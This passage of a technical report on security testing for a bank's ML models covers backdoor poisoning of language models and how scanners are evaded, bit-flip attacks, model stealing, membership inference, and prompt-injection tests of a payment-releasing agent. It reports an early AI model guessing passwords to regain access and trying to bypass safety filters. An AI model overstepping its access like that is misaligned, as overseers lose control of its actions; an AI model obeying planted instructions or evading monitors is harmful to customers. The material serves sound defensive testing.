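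The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but needed no more poisoned documents. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones they needed. A tester who sets the attacker's budget only as a percentage could therefore badly underestimate the risk to a large model, because 0.1% of the training data can be millions of documents, while a real attacker may need only a few hundred.

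The experiments don't show that 250 web pages would compromise a commercial chatbot. The backdoors were simple, such as making the model write gibberish or switch from English to German. The language-switching backdoor slowly weakened when the researchers continued training on clean text, and they didn't test whether backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

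Few organisations can afford to train 72 language models. A much cheaper method, which Souly and colleagues used for some experiments, is to take a published model from halfway through its training and continue training it with poisoned data. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data.

### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

A bank that buys its model can't repeat the training, so it has to examine the finished model. According to Reese and colleagues, the TrojAI teams mainly used two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has others for comparison, but the signs become too faint in large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes far more computing but was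 arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

Both methods can raise an alarm when nobody has sabotaged anything. Models often pick up false shortcuts from their training data, such as linking cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit these much as they would a planted trigger. An alarm is therefore worth investigating even if the supplier is honest. Tools built for images tended to fail on text until the teams had done substantial extra work.

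Language models are especially hard because a trigger can be almost any text, or even a subject or tone. Microsoft built a scanner for them that relies on three regularities it observed in backdoored models:

- They tend to reveal memorised pieces of the data that planted the backdoor, including the trigger.
- A trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the output much less random.
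- Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor.

The scanner collects memorised text from the model, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. It needs the model's files, so it doesn't work on a model that the bank can only query over the internet.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but with only 13 clean models, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 21%, by the calculation used earlier for tests without failures. The scanner was also tested on six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, which is a more variable output. It recovered a working trigger for most but not all of them.

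The scanner also depends on the model outputting its poisoned data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise rather than a fixed phrase. Only 1 of the 512 texts the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

An attacker who knows how a detection tool works can also design a backdoor to evade it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that reads part of the trigger directly from the weights. It succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. When the attacker avoided the layers the method examines and disguised those layers, it succeeded on none of 16 models. In eight of those models, plain random noise was enough of a disguise, and the backdoor still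 worked every time.

A clean scan is therefore weak evidence unless the tester knows which backdoors the tool can detect. The tester can learn this by planting backdoors, including some designed to evade the tool, in copies of a similar model and counting how many the tool detects. If a scan finds a backdoor, the bank should reject the model rather than try to repair it, because Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as an unsolved problem.

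Small trees are much easier to check. To let through only payments of exactly 0.777, a tree needs one threshold just below that amount and another just above it, so the tester can list every leaf that covers a suspiciously narrow range of inputs. In a large tree ensemble, a search for glitches might reveal such a range.

### Limiting each record to one sub-model

In an ordinary random forest, each training record can affect many of the trees, so a few false records might change the result of the vote. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) avoids this by dividing the data into separate parts, training one sub-model on each, and having the sub-models vote. A hash of each record determines which part it goes to, so an attacker can't move other people's records to different parts by adding his own.

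Adding or removing a record affects only one sub-model, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 50 sub-models vote 40 to 10 that a payment is fraud. After 14 additions or removals, the vote is at worst 26 to 24 and the payment stays flagged. A fifteenth could produce a 25 to 25 tie, so the payment is guaranteed to stay flagged after 15 changes only if ties count as fraud.

A relabelled record counts as one removal and one addition, which may affect two different sub-models. The same vote therefore guarantees the answer against only seven relabelled payments. Levine and Feizi have a second version for attackers who can change only labels. It assigns records to parts without using their labels, which brings the guarantee back to 14.

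The guarantee holds only if each sub-model depends solely on the records in its part. The developer has to sort the records before training and fix the random seed, or the same records could produce a different sub-model.

The table shows the published results for additions and removals. The certified number is the attack size at which half the test images are both classified correctly and provably safe.

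| Task | Training images | Sub-models | Certified number | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 89.20% |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 4 | 55.90% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% |

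More sub-models allow a larger winning margin, but each has less data to learn from. This trade-off is acceptable for the digits. On the photographs, an ensemble of 50 sub-models gets about 3 in 10 images wrong even without an attack, and increasing the number to 250 worsens both accuracy and the guarantee. The second version does far better against false labels because every sub-model can learn from all the images and only the labels are divided up. With 1,000 sub-models, its guarantee on the photographs covered up to 392 false labels, at 89.02% accuracy.

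Frauds are rare, so dividing the training data among sub-models would quickly weaken a bank's fraud detector. If the bank has 1,000 known frauds, each of 50 sub-models gets about 20. The tester should measure how many frauds the divided detector misses before the bank decides whether the guarantee is worth having.

The guarantee can cover backdoors too, assuming the trigger would not fool a model trained without poisoned data (*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2023). The same paper describes bagging, which trains each sub-model on a random sample, as giving only probabilistic guarantees. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger guarantees by using each record in several sub-models in a controlled way.

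Dividing the data more cleverly may not help much more. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its unproven conjecture is right, both methods are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the sub-models learn as much as possible from the data they have. Larger guarantees would then have to come mainly from models that need fewer examples.

### Changes to parameters in memory

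An attacker can also alter the model after training, while it is running. A computer commonly stores each parameter as 32 bits, and changing one bit can change the number greatly. The first linear detector in this report had a weight of 2 for the amount. In the usual format, flipping one particular bit turns 2 into 0. The score of the thief's payment then drops from 1.3 to −0.3, and the detector no longer flags anything.

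Attackers can flip bits in memory that they have no permission to write to. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so rapidly that electrical disturbance changes bits in neighbouring rows. *DeepHammer* (2020) used this against neural networks. The attack scans the memory for bits it can flip, calculates which of them would do the most damage to the network, and flips those.

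Later work used bit flips to insert backdoors. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) searches for a trigger and the bits to flip together, within the hardware's realistic limit of about one flip per page of memory. According to *ROBBIN* (2026), the more recent OneFlip attack needs to flip only one bit in the entire model. *ROBBIN* also warns that published success rates often come from a single favourable run on one device. Real attacks also flip nearby bits by accident, which can ruin the backdoor or the model's accuracy, and the pattern differs from chip to chip. A tester who only edits the weights in software may therefore overstate how reliably an attacker could insert a backdoor.

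There seems to be much less research on trees. *BarkBeetle* (2025) disturbs a chip's voltage while the chip runs a decision tree, but does so to steal the tree, not to change its answers permanently. It suggests Rowhammer as an alternative for future work. There is no reason in the arithmetic to think that trees are safer. If a tree flags only payment amounts above 0.5, flipping one bit can raise that threshold to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which no payment will exceed. Flipping the last bit instead would move the threshold by less than a millionth. The tester can simulate every possible flip in a small tree and list the ones that let known frauds through.

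Checking a model file's hash only at loading does not detect later changes to the parameters in memory. Suppose the server verifies the file at 9:00 and copies the parameters into memory, and an attacker flips a bit in that copy at 10:00. The file on disk is unchanged and its hash still matches, but the server will use the altered model until someone restarts it.

The server can instead hash the parameters in memory at regular intervals. If it converts them to another number format when it loads them, the bank needs a reference hash of the converted version, made on a machine it trusts. Sending a few known frauds through the detector every minute takes less computation and would expose the weight of 0 at once. It would probably miss a backdoor, though, because the detector's outputs for payments without the trigger stay the same. The tester can try out either check by flipping bits in a running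 copy and recording how long the alarm takes, since an hourly hash could give a thief almost an hour to send payments through.

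## Testing confidentiality and availability

An outsider who can only send payments and read the answers can still harm the bank by learning how its detector works or whose payments it was trained on, or by slowing it down with payments that take a long time to process. ETSI's 2025 report lists reverse engineering, tracing outputs back to training data, and floods of requests among the causes that testers should assess.

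To test confidentiality, the tester has to check whether an outsider can copy the model, tell whether a particular record was in the training data, or rebuild the training records. Each attack needs its own test, because a model that is hard to copy may still reveal its training data.

### Copying linear models and trees

The linear detector with weights of 3 for amount and −2 for age, and a constant of −0.5, is easy to copy if it returns its exact score:

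| Amount and age sent | Score returned | What the thief learns |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −0.5 | The constant is −0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 2.5 | The weight for amount is 3 |
| (0, 1) | −2.5 | The weight for age is −2 |

A linear model with d inputs has d weights and one constant, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to recover them. Logistic regression returns a probability p, but ln(p / (1 − p)) converts it back to the linear score. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied logistic regression models this way with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. An attacker can then use the copy to find the smallest change that gets any given payment through, without sending the bank anything.

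This doesn't work on a decision tree, whose output jumps instead of changing smoothly. For trees, Tramèr and colleagues instead used the confidence value that many services return with each answer. Each leaf tends to have its own value, so the attacker can tell when a changed input reaches a different leaf.

To copy the tree that flags payments with an amount above 0.6 and an age below 0.4, the thief sends an amount of 0.8 and an age of 0.3 and gets "fraud, 88%". He raises the age to 1 and gets "honest, 91%", so a threshold must lie between 0.3 and 1. Halving that interval ten times locates the threshold to within 0.001. He does the same for the amount, then repeats the search from each new leaf he finds. If two leaves return the same answer and confidence, he may miss the threshold between them.

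The researchers tried this on eight public trees from BigML, an online machine-learning service. A tree with 26 leaves took 1,722 queries, and one with 318 leaves took 101,057. The service also accepted inputs with missing values. A prediction stops at the first node that tests a missing value, so the attacker can work out the tree from the top down. This cut the queries to 1,150 and 29,609, respectively.

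### Copying neural networks

A neural network has more unknown parameters, and an attacker usually has to fit them by trial and error. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a small network with 2,225 parameters. Their copy agreed with the original on 98.17% of test inputs after 1,112 queries and on 99.96% after 11,125 queries.

Exact copies are possible in principle if the neurons replace negative numbers with zero. The score then follows straight lines and bends wherever a neuron switches on. Consider the example network from earlier:

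score = 2 × max(0, amount − age) + max(0, amount + age − 1) − 0.5

If the thief holds the age at 0.3 and raises the amount from 0 to 1, the slope of the score starts at 0, rises to 2 at an amount of 0.3, and rises to 3 at 0.7. With the age at 0.4, the slope changes at 0.4 and 0.6. One neuron must therefore switch on where the amount equals the age, and the other where the amount and the age add up to 1. The increases in slope, 2 and 1, are the neurons' weights in the score. The thief needs very precise scores to find where the slope changes, and the work grows quickly in networks with many neurons and layers.

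Hiding the scores makes copying more expensive but doesn't prevent it. The table shows what Tramèr and colleagues needed with and without confidence values.

| Model | Queries with confidence values | Queries with answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 41 on average, for an exact copy | 827 on average, for over 99% agreement |
| Decision tree with 26 leaves | 1,150, for an exact copy | Not tested |
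| Neural networks with 20 hidden neurons | 5,410 on average, for over 99.9% agreement | 108,200 on average, for about 99% agreement |

Size matters as well as family. The tree with 318 leaves took more queries than any of these networks did with confidence values.

To test for copying, the tester can try to copy the model using as many queries as a real outsider could make, then measure how often the copy agrees with the original. The result depends on the inputs used for the comparison. One copied spam tree agreed with the original on 100% of inputs chosen at random from the whole range, but on only 87.2% of realistic ones. The tester should also craft inputs that evade the copy and try them on the original, since an attacker doesn't need a perfect copy for this. According to Tramèr and colleagues, copies with about 80% agreement were good enough for Papernot and colleagues' attacks of this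 kind.

### Copying ensembles through explanations

Tramèr and colleagues suspected that ensembles would be harder to copy, but did not test any. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) showed in *From Counterfactuals to Trees* that an attacker can copy random forests and boosted trees exactly if the service explains its decisions with counterfactuals. A counterfactual is the nearest input that would have received a different answer.

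For the example tree, the thief starts in the middle of the graph, at (0.5, 0.5), which the tree classifies as honest. The nearest point classified as fraud has an amount just above 0.6 and an age just below 0.4, so one explanation reveals both thresholds. He splits the graph at those values and repeats the query within each piece. If the service finds no point in a piece with a different answer, he knows that the tree gives the same answer throughout that piece.

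The number of queries can grow very quickly with the number of inputs. By their formula, copying a model with ten thresholds per input takes at most 241 queries if it has two inputs, but could take about 52 billion if it has ten. The attacker can stop early and still have a usable, though imperfect, copy.

The attack requires the service to return the exact nearest counterfactual and to search only within a region that the attacker chooses. A bank that tells customers "your account is too new" reveals much less. But if the bank offers exact counterfactuals, the tester should include them in the copying test.

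### Who was in the training data?

Suppose a bank trains a detector only on payments by customers who reported a stolen card. Anyone who can tell that a neighbour's payment was in the training data then knows that the neighbour had a card stolen.

The simplest membership test guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's loss on it is low, meaning that the model gives a confident, correct answer. The test relies on models usually doing better on records they have trained on. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tried it on a network trained on half of the CIFAR-10 photographs. The guesses were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. But some photographs are easy for a model whether or not it has trained on them, and among the 1% with the lowest losses, which the test rates as most likely to be training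 data, only 48% of the guesses were right.

Carlini and colleagues therefore developed a likelihood-ratio test, which judges each record by its own standard:

1. Train many shadow models, which imitate the target, on random halves of the available data. Each record is then in the training data of half of them.
2. For each record, note the probability p that each shadow model gives to the correct answer, and convert it to ln(p / (1 − p)).
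3. Fit one bell curve to the values from models that trained on the record and another to the values from models that did not.
4. Get the target model's value for the record, and divide the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second.

Suppose the target's value for an unusual payment is 4.5. The shadow models trained on that payment average 4 and the others average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio is e³, or about 20, which is strong evidence that the payment was in the training data. For an ordinary payment, the averages might be 4.6 and 4.5. A value of 4.5 then gives a ratio of almost exactly 1, so the attacker learns almost nothing. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) also reports that setting the threshold separately for each record greatly improves these attacks.

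### Why average accuracy misleads

An attacker who correctly identifies a few people with near certainty does more harm than one who is right slightly more often than chance about everybody. Carlini and colleagues compare an attack that is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses for the rest with an attack that is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is useful to an attacker.

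They recommend reporting the true-positive rate (the share of members correctly identified) at a fixed, very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members wrongly identified as members). Random guessing makes the two rates equal. The table compares the two tests. In it, WikiText-103 refers to a small GPT-2 language model trained on text from that collection.

| Training data | Test | Average accuracy | Members named at 0.1% false positives | Members named at 0.001% false positives |
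|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Low loss | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Likelihood ratio | 63.8% | 8.4% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Low loss | 78.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Likelihood ratio | 82.6% | 27.6% | 11.2% |
| WikiText-103 | Low loss | 50.0% | 0.1% | 0.00% |
| WikiText-103 | Likelihood ratio | 65.6% | 1.4% | 0.09% |

On CIFAR-10, the likelihood-ratio test is only about four percentage points more accurate on average, but it identifies members that the simpler test cannot. The language model leaked less than the image models at these rates. That model was tiny by current standards and was trained on the same text 20 times, so the result is a poor guide to today's language models. Every target model was a neural network, so the table doesn't show whether trees or forests leak less.

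The false-positive rate has to be very low because members may be rare. Suppose an outsider checks 100,000 people, of whom 100 were in the training data. If the attack works as well as it did on CIFAR-10, then at a false-positive rate of 0.1% he would name about 8 members and 100 non-members, so he would be wrong about most of the people he named. At 0.001%, he would name about 2 members and 1 non-member.

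### Running a membership test

The bank is well placed to run this test because it has the data. It can use the same shadow models to test every record, and training a few hundred is practical if the model is small. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 for CIFAR-10 at six minutes each, about 26 hours in total. They also tested a version that requires less computation and uses only models that were not trained on the record. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified at most 20% fewer members.

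The tester needs many records that were not in the training data. With 1,000, a rate of 0.1% means one mistake, so 10,000 or more would give a steadier figure. The bell curves may also fit a single decision tree badly, because the tree can return at most one value per leaf. Counting how often each value occurs would be safer instead.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) describes black-box attacks as nearly as effective as white-box ones, because a record's final loss is the best single clue to membership. It also reports that the likelihood-ratio test's success is strongly related to the ratio of the model's test loss to its training loss. The bank could calculate the loss ratio after every retraining and run the full test when it rises.

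The ratio shouldn't replace the full test before a first release, because simple comparisons of training and test performance can mislead. Carlini and colleagues found that, at low false-positive rates, their CIFAR-10 networks were easier to attack than their ImageNet networks, even though the CIFAR-10 networks did better on new images.

### Rebuilding records from a forest

An attacker who has the model's file may be able to recover the training records themselves. Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues did this with random forests from scikit-learn, a widely used software library, in *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset* (2024). By default, scikit-learn stores how many training records of each class passed through every question and leaf.

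Two tiny trees show why these counts are revealing. Suppose a bank trained them on three payments, one fraud and two honest:

- The first tree asks whether the card is foreign. The "yes" leaf holds the fraud, and the "no" leaf holds both honest payments.
- The second tree asks whether the account is new. The "yes" leaf holds the fraud and one honest payment, and the "no" leaf holds the other honest payment.

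The fraud must have involved a foreign card and a new account. Both honest payments used domestic cards, one from a new account and the other from an old account. The attacker has recovered every field of every record.

With more records, the counts show how many payments have each answer but not which ones, so the attacker has to match the payments across trees. Ferry and colleagues used a constraint solver for this matching problem, and it often succeeded even though the problem is NP-hard.

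The experiments used criminal records, census data and credit-card data, with 15 to 22 yes-or-no fields per record, and most forests were trained on samples of 100 records. When the forests were trained without bagging, which gives each tree a separate random sample, the solver recovered every field from the deepest forests. With 100 trees, this took about 100 to 200 seconds on average, depending on the dataset.

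Bagging reduced the share of fields the attack recovered to about 90–95%. A typical record still had only one or two wrong fields, although some of the correct ones could be lucky guesses. Bagging protects the data by hiding how many times each record was used in each tree. When the researchers gave the attack the best available estimate of these counts, the errors nearly disappeared. Bagging also made the reconstruction problem much harder to solve. On the credit-card data, with 100 trees of unlimited depth, the solver found no answer within its time limit in four of five runs.

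Without bagging, the solver recovered 1,500 criminal records with no errors in about two hours, and the time grew roughly as the number of records to the power 1.7. A bank's training set would be far larger, and at that rate a million records would take about 15 years to recover. This gives a large bank some protection, but not a hospital with a few hundred patients, and solvers keep improving. The forest's accuracy does not affect the risk, because even a forest that predicts badly can record its training data in detail.

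The simplest precaution is to remove the counts before giving anyone the file, keeping only the answers or probabilities the detector needs. This blocks the published attack but doesn't prove the data is safe, because Ferry and colleagues leave attacks that don't use the counts to future work.

Copying a model can also help an attacker reconstruct its training data. Tramèr and colleagues copied a face-recognition model with 41,216 queries and used the copy to reconstruct recognisable faces of all 40 people it had learned. Attacking the original directly would have taken about 800,000 queries. This type of attack recovers what a class looks like in general, so it would not reconstruct individual payments from a class called "fraud". It revealed individuals here because each class was one person.

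### What the defences cost

Rounding the scores is easy but often gives weak protection. For logistic models with several classes, Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places did not hinder copying. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one that saw only the answers. Rounding protects some trees better, because more leaves then share a value. Rounding to three or four places badly weakened the attack on most of the classification trees, but the attacks on two of them withstood rounding until only two places were left. An analyst ranking suspicious payments might manage with two decimal places, so the bank should ask before assuming that anyone needs more.

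Query limits work best together with hidden scores. With 100 queries a day, an attacker could copy a typical logistic model in an afternoon and the 26-leaf tree in 12 days. Copying the networks from their answers alone, without scores, would take almost three years, unless the attacker opened more accounts. A tight limit also hinders honest shops that send thousands of payments a day.

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee about training data. Developers add random noise during training so that no single record can affect the model much. In its strictest form, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. For any membership test, it follows that:

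true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate

Under differential privacy with ε = 1, a test with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can identify at most 0.27% of members. With ε = 5, the limit rises to 14.8%, above the 8.4% that the likelihood-ratio test achieved on CIFAR-10 without differential privacy. A supplier's claim that a model is "differentially private" therefore means little without the value of ε.

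The noise can also make the model useless. In *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests*, Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues (2025) extended the forest attack to account for the noise. They found that forests with meaningful privacy guarantees could still leak substantial parts of their training data. The only forests that fully resisted the attack predicted no better than a model that always gives the same answer.

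Results for neural networks may be better or worse, so the bank should train its own model at several values of ε and compare how many frauds each version misses with how many training-set members an attack identifies. Fraud detection is difficult here because frauds are rare, and noise that hides one record can easily hide a pattern that appears in only ten records.

Differential privacy doesn't stop people from copying a model either. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a training method that ignores the data and sets every weight to zero, which is perfectly private but produces a model that anyone can copy.

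### Which models an attacker can slow down

Testing availability means checking whether the detector still returns results in time when someone chooses inputs to slow it down. A decision tree evaluates at most as many conditions as its depth, which is the number of conditions on its longest path. For a forest or boosted ensemble, the maximum is the sum of its trees' depths, so 100 trees of depth 10 evaluate at most 1,000 conditions per payment. A linear model does the same arithmetic for every payment.

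A simple neural network also does the same amount of arithmetic for every input, but some hardware saves time and energy by skipping operations on zeros. In the example network, a payment of (0.2, 0.5) leaves both neurons at zero, while the thief's payment of (0.8, 0.3) activates both. An attacker can cancel the saving by looking for inputs that activate as many neurons as possible. Researchers use the term "sponge examples" for inputs designed to use as much time or energy as possible.

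*The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) describes two ways to make inputs that raise an image classifier's energy use or latency. One follows gradients and requires access to the model's internals. The other is a genetic algorithm, which can work without that access. It starts with random images, keeps the most effective ones and varies them. The paper also presents simpler attacks that worked about as well in a fraction of the computing time, so a tester can start with those.

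Language models are more exposed because the amount of computation varies with the text. Unusual strings split into more tokens, and some inputs lead to much longer outputs. According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), the original sponge experiments increased the energy use and delay of language models by up to roughly 30 times. In a black-box test of a commercial translation service, a single input raised the response time from about a millisecond to several seconds. The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) also covers attacks on networks that adapt their computation to each input.

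An attacker can also build the slowdown into the model. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) altered the training so that the model used more time and energy on every input. The attack removed almost all the benefit of hardware that skips zeros, and it required control of only a few training updates. A bank that outsources training should therefore compare the delivered model's speed and energy use with those of a similar model it trained itself.

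### A load test that looks for the costliest inputs

An ordinary load test replays typical traffic at higher and higher volumes, so it can miss an attack that uses few requests. Suppose a server handles one payment at a time, each taking 10 milliseconds, and 50 payments arrive every second, which keeps it busy half the time. If an attack makes 5% of the payments take 30 times as long, the average rises to 24.5 milliseconds. The server can handle only about 41 payments a second at that rate, so the queue keeps growing. Limiting the number of requests would not help, because that number hasn't changed.

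The tester can look for such payments as follows:

1. Replay normal traffic on the hardware the bank will use, and record the time and energy for each answer.
2. Build a pool of candidates from the slowest past inputs, the longest inputs the system accepts and random ones.
3. Measure each candidate, keep the costliest, make small changes to them and repeat.
4. Measure the winners again in random order, because network delays add noise and a cache can make a repeated input look cheap.
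5. Mix the winners into normal traffic in growing proportions, and record the share of honest payments that the system answers in time.

The tester should run this test on the whole system, even if the model is a small tree. The tree may need only ten questions, but software that fetches a customer's payment history first could take far longer for a customer with 100,000 past payments.

The bank can limit the length of inputs and outputs for models that process text. With any model, it can also stop a calculation that runs past a time limit, set a little above the time the slowest normal payment takes. The tester then has to check what happens to a payment when the detector is stopped before it finishes. If the system lets the payment through, a thief can avoid the detector by making a payment that takes too long to check. If the system blocks it, some honest customers' payments will fail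 whenever the server is busy. Sending it to a member of staff avoids both problems only while there are few such payments, so the load test should also count how many reach the staff each hour.

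## Testing language models and agents

Suppose the bank also uses a language model to answer customers' questions about their payments. If the bank connects the model to tools (programs that it can call), the model can look up a payment, release one that the fraud detector has blocked, or send an email. A language model that carries out tasks by calling tools is a kind of agent. When this agent fails, it may already have released the money, whereas a failure of the fraud detector gives a payment the wrong label.

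### Instructions and data in one channel

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into material that an agent will read while working for somebody else. For example, a customer asks an agent which of her payments are in dispute. The agent fetches the records, including one whose reference field contains a thief's instruction to release the payment.

The attack can work because the model receives the bank's instructions, the customer's question and the thief's note as a single stream of tokens. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) explains that there is no reliable way to mark some of those tokens as commands and the rest as data. The fraud detector doesn't have this problem because it treats anything in the amount field as a number.

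Because the thief's note is prose, testers also have no small set of perturbations to search and no practical way to prove that every possible note fails. Gradient attacks can help testers find effective wording, but a thief may succeed without them, just by writing a persuasive sentence.

The damage depends on what the agent can do. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world, because one injected note can then make it send the data to an attacker. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" allows an agent to have no more than two of these three without a human's approval. A tester can check which of the three an agent has from its list of tools before running any attack. The bank's agent has all three. Taking away its email would make data harder to steal, but the thief's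 note could still make the agent release a payment, so the bank should also check which tools can move money.

### The properties of an agent

The properties chosen for the fraud detector still apply, but most need a new definition. An agent also needs one more, scope.

| Property | What it means for an agent | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Output integrity | It follows only instructions from people authorised to give them | Share of planted instructions that it carries out |
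| Reliability | It completes the same task correctly each time | Share of repeated runs that it completes correctly |
| Confidentiality | It does not reveal data in its context (the text it is working with) to people who shouldn't have it | Share of attempts that extract a planted secret |
| Availability | The cost of a task stays within a limit | Most tokens, tool calls or money that one task uses |
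| Scope | It uses only the systems and actions that the task allows | Share of runs with at least one unauthorised action |

Testing reliability requires repeated runs because the model picks tokens partly at random. An agent that completes a task correctly 90% of the time has only about a 35% chance of getting it right ten times in a row, so one successful demonstration is weak evidence of reliability.

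Scope differs from integrity because an agent can exceed its scope without any attacker. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes an early version that was accidentally logged out of a service during an evaluation and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. The company also found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. At that rate, a million outputs could still contain up to 100 attempts.

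Published guidance can help testers avoid leaving something out. The security organisation OWASP released version 1.0 of its AI Testing Guide in November 2025, according to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. The guide lists 32 tests in four layers: 14 for the application, 7 for the model, 6 for the infrastructure and 5 for the data. Its tests for indirect prompt injection, leaks of sensitive data, limits on an agent's behaviour and resource exhaustion correspond closely to the table above. The guide also covers the software around the model.

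International standards are less developed. ISO (2025) published TS 42119-2, which applies the ISO/IEC/IEEE software testing standards to AI and uses the system's risks to choose the tests. In January 2026, the certification company SGS (2026) listed a part on red teaming (testing by people who play the attacker) as under development. ISO describes another part, on systems that generate text from text prompts, as a working group's draft. The draft's scope suggests it will help more with testing the bank's written answers than with testing an agent that releases payments.

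### How a prompt-injection test works

A widely used test, *AgentDojo* (2024), has 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes its four simulated settings, which are an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and a team chat. A test for the bank's agent could follow the same steps:

1. Give the agent an ordinary task in a simulated bank, such as listing a customer's disputed payments, and record whether it succeeds.
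2. Put an instruction where an attacker could write one, such as a reference field, and run the task again.
3. Inspect the simulated bank afterwards to see whether the agent released the payment.
4. Give the agent the planted instruction as an ordinary request from an authorised user, to confirm that it is able to carry it out.

The fourth step catches a faulty test. If the release tool is broken, every attack will fail and the agent will look safe.

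The test produces two scores. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the agent carries out the planted instruction, and usefulness is the share in which it completes the user's task. Testers need both, because an agent that stops working whenever it sees something odd will have a low attack success rate but will also leave the user's task unfinished.

*INFUSE* (2026), a newer benchmark, shows that one model can resist hijacking better than another yet complete fewer tasks under attack. Attackers hijacked Claude Haiku 4.5 in 8.4% of runs and GPT-4o-mini in 33.8%. Under attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6% for Haiku and from 77.5% to 62.6% for GPT-4o-mini.

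Another language model judged the results behind those figures. When programs checked the results instead, GPT-4o-mini's completion rate without an attack was 37.5%, about half the judge's figure. The choice of test oracle therefore affected the results more than the attack did. For actions such as releasing a payment, inspecting the simulated bank's records is safer than asking a model whether the agent behaved well.

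Some attacks are also hidden from the user. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which an attack usually had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so a real attacker would usually find it harder. Customers and testers who read only the agent's reply would not notice attacks like these.

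### The choice of attacks

A large collection of successful attacks may contain very few distinct ideas. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used two automated tools to attack the same small model. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tried new attacks on 40 tasks known to be weak spots. In the worst case, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 tasks, and the copy trained on the smaller one failed on 11.

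The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few successful tricks. With only 40 tasks, chance could explain part of the difference, but the smaller collection gave the better defence in three of the four set-ups. When a supplier reports thousands of attacks, the bank should therefore ask how many different techniques those attacks use.

The same researchers built a defence that rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Ready-made attacks on AgentDojo then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who rewrote their instructions over about 250 tries still exploited up to 10% of the 40 weak spots. One retrained model completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86% before retraining. A filter that discards suspicious documents blocked slightly more attacks than this defence in one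 test, but the agent behind it completed only 16.19% of its tasks.

According to Dziemian and colleagues, adaptive attacks can easily bypass published defences that had reported an attack success rate of zero.

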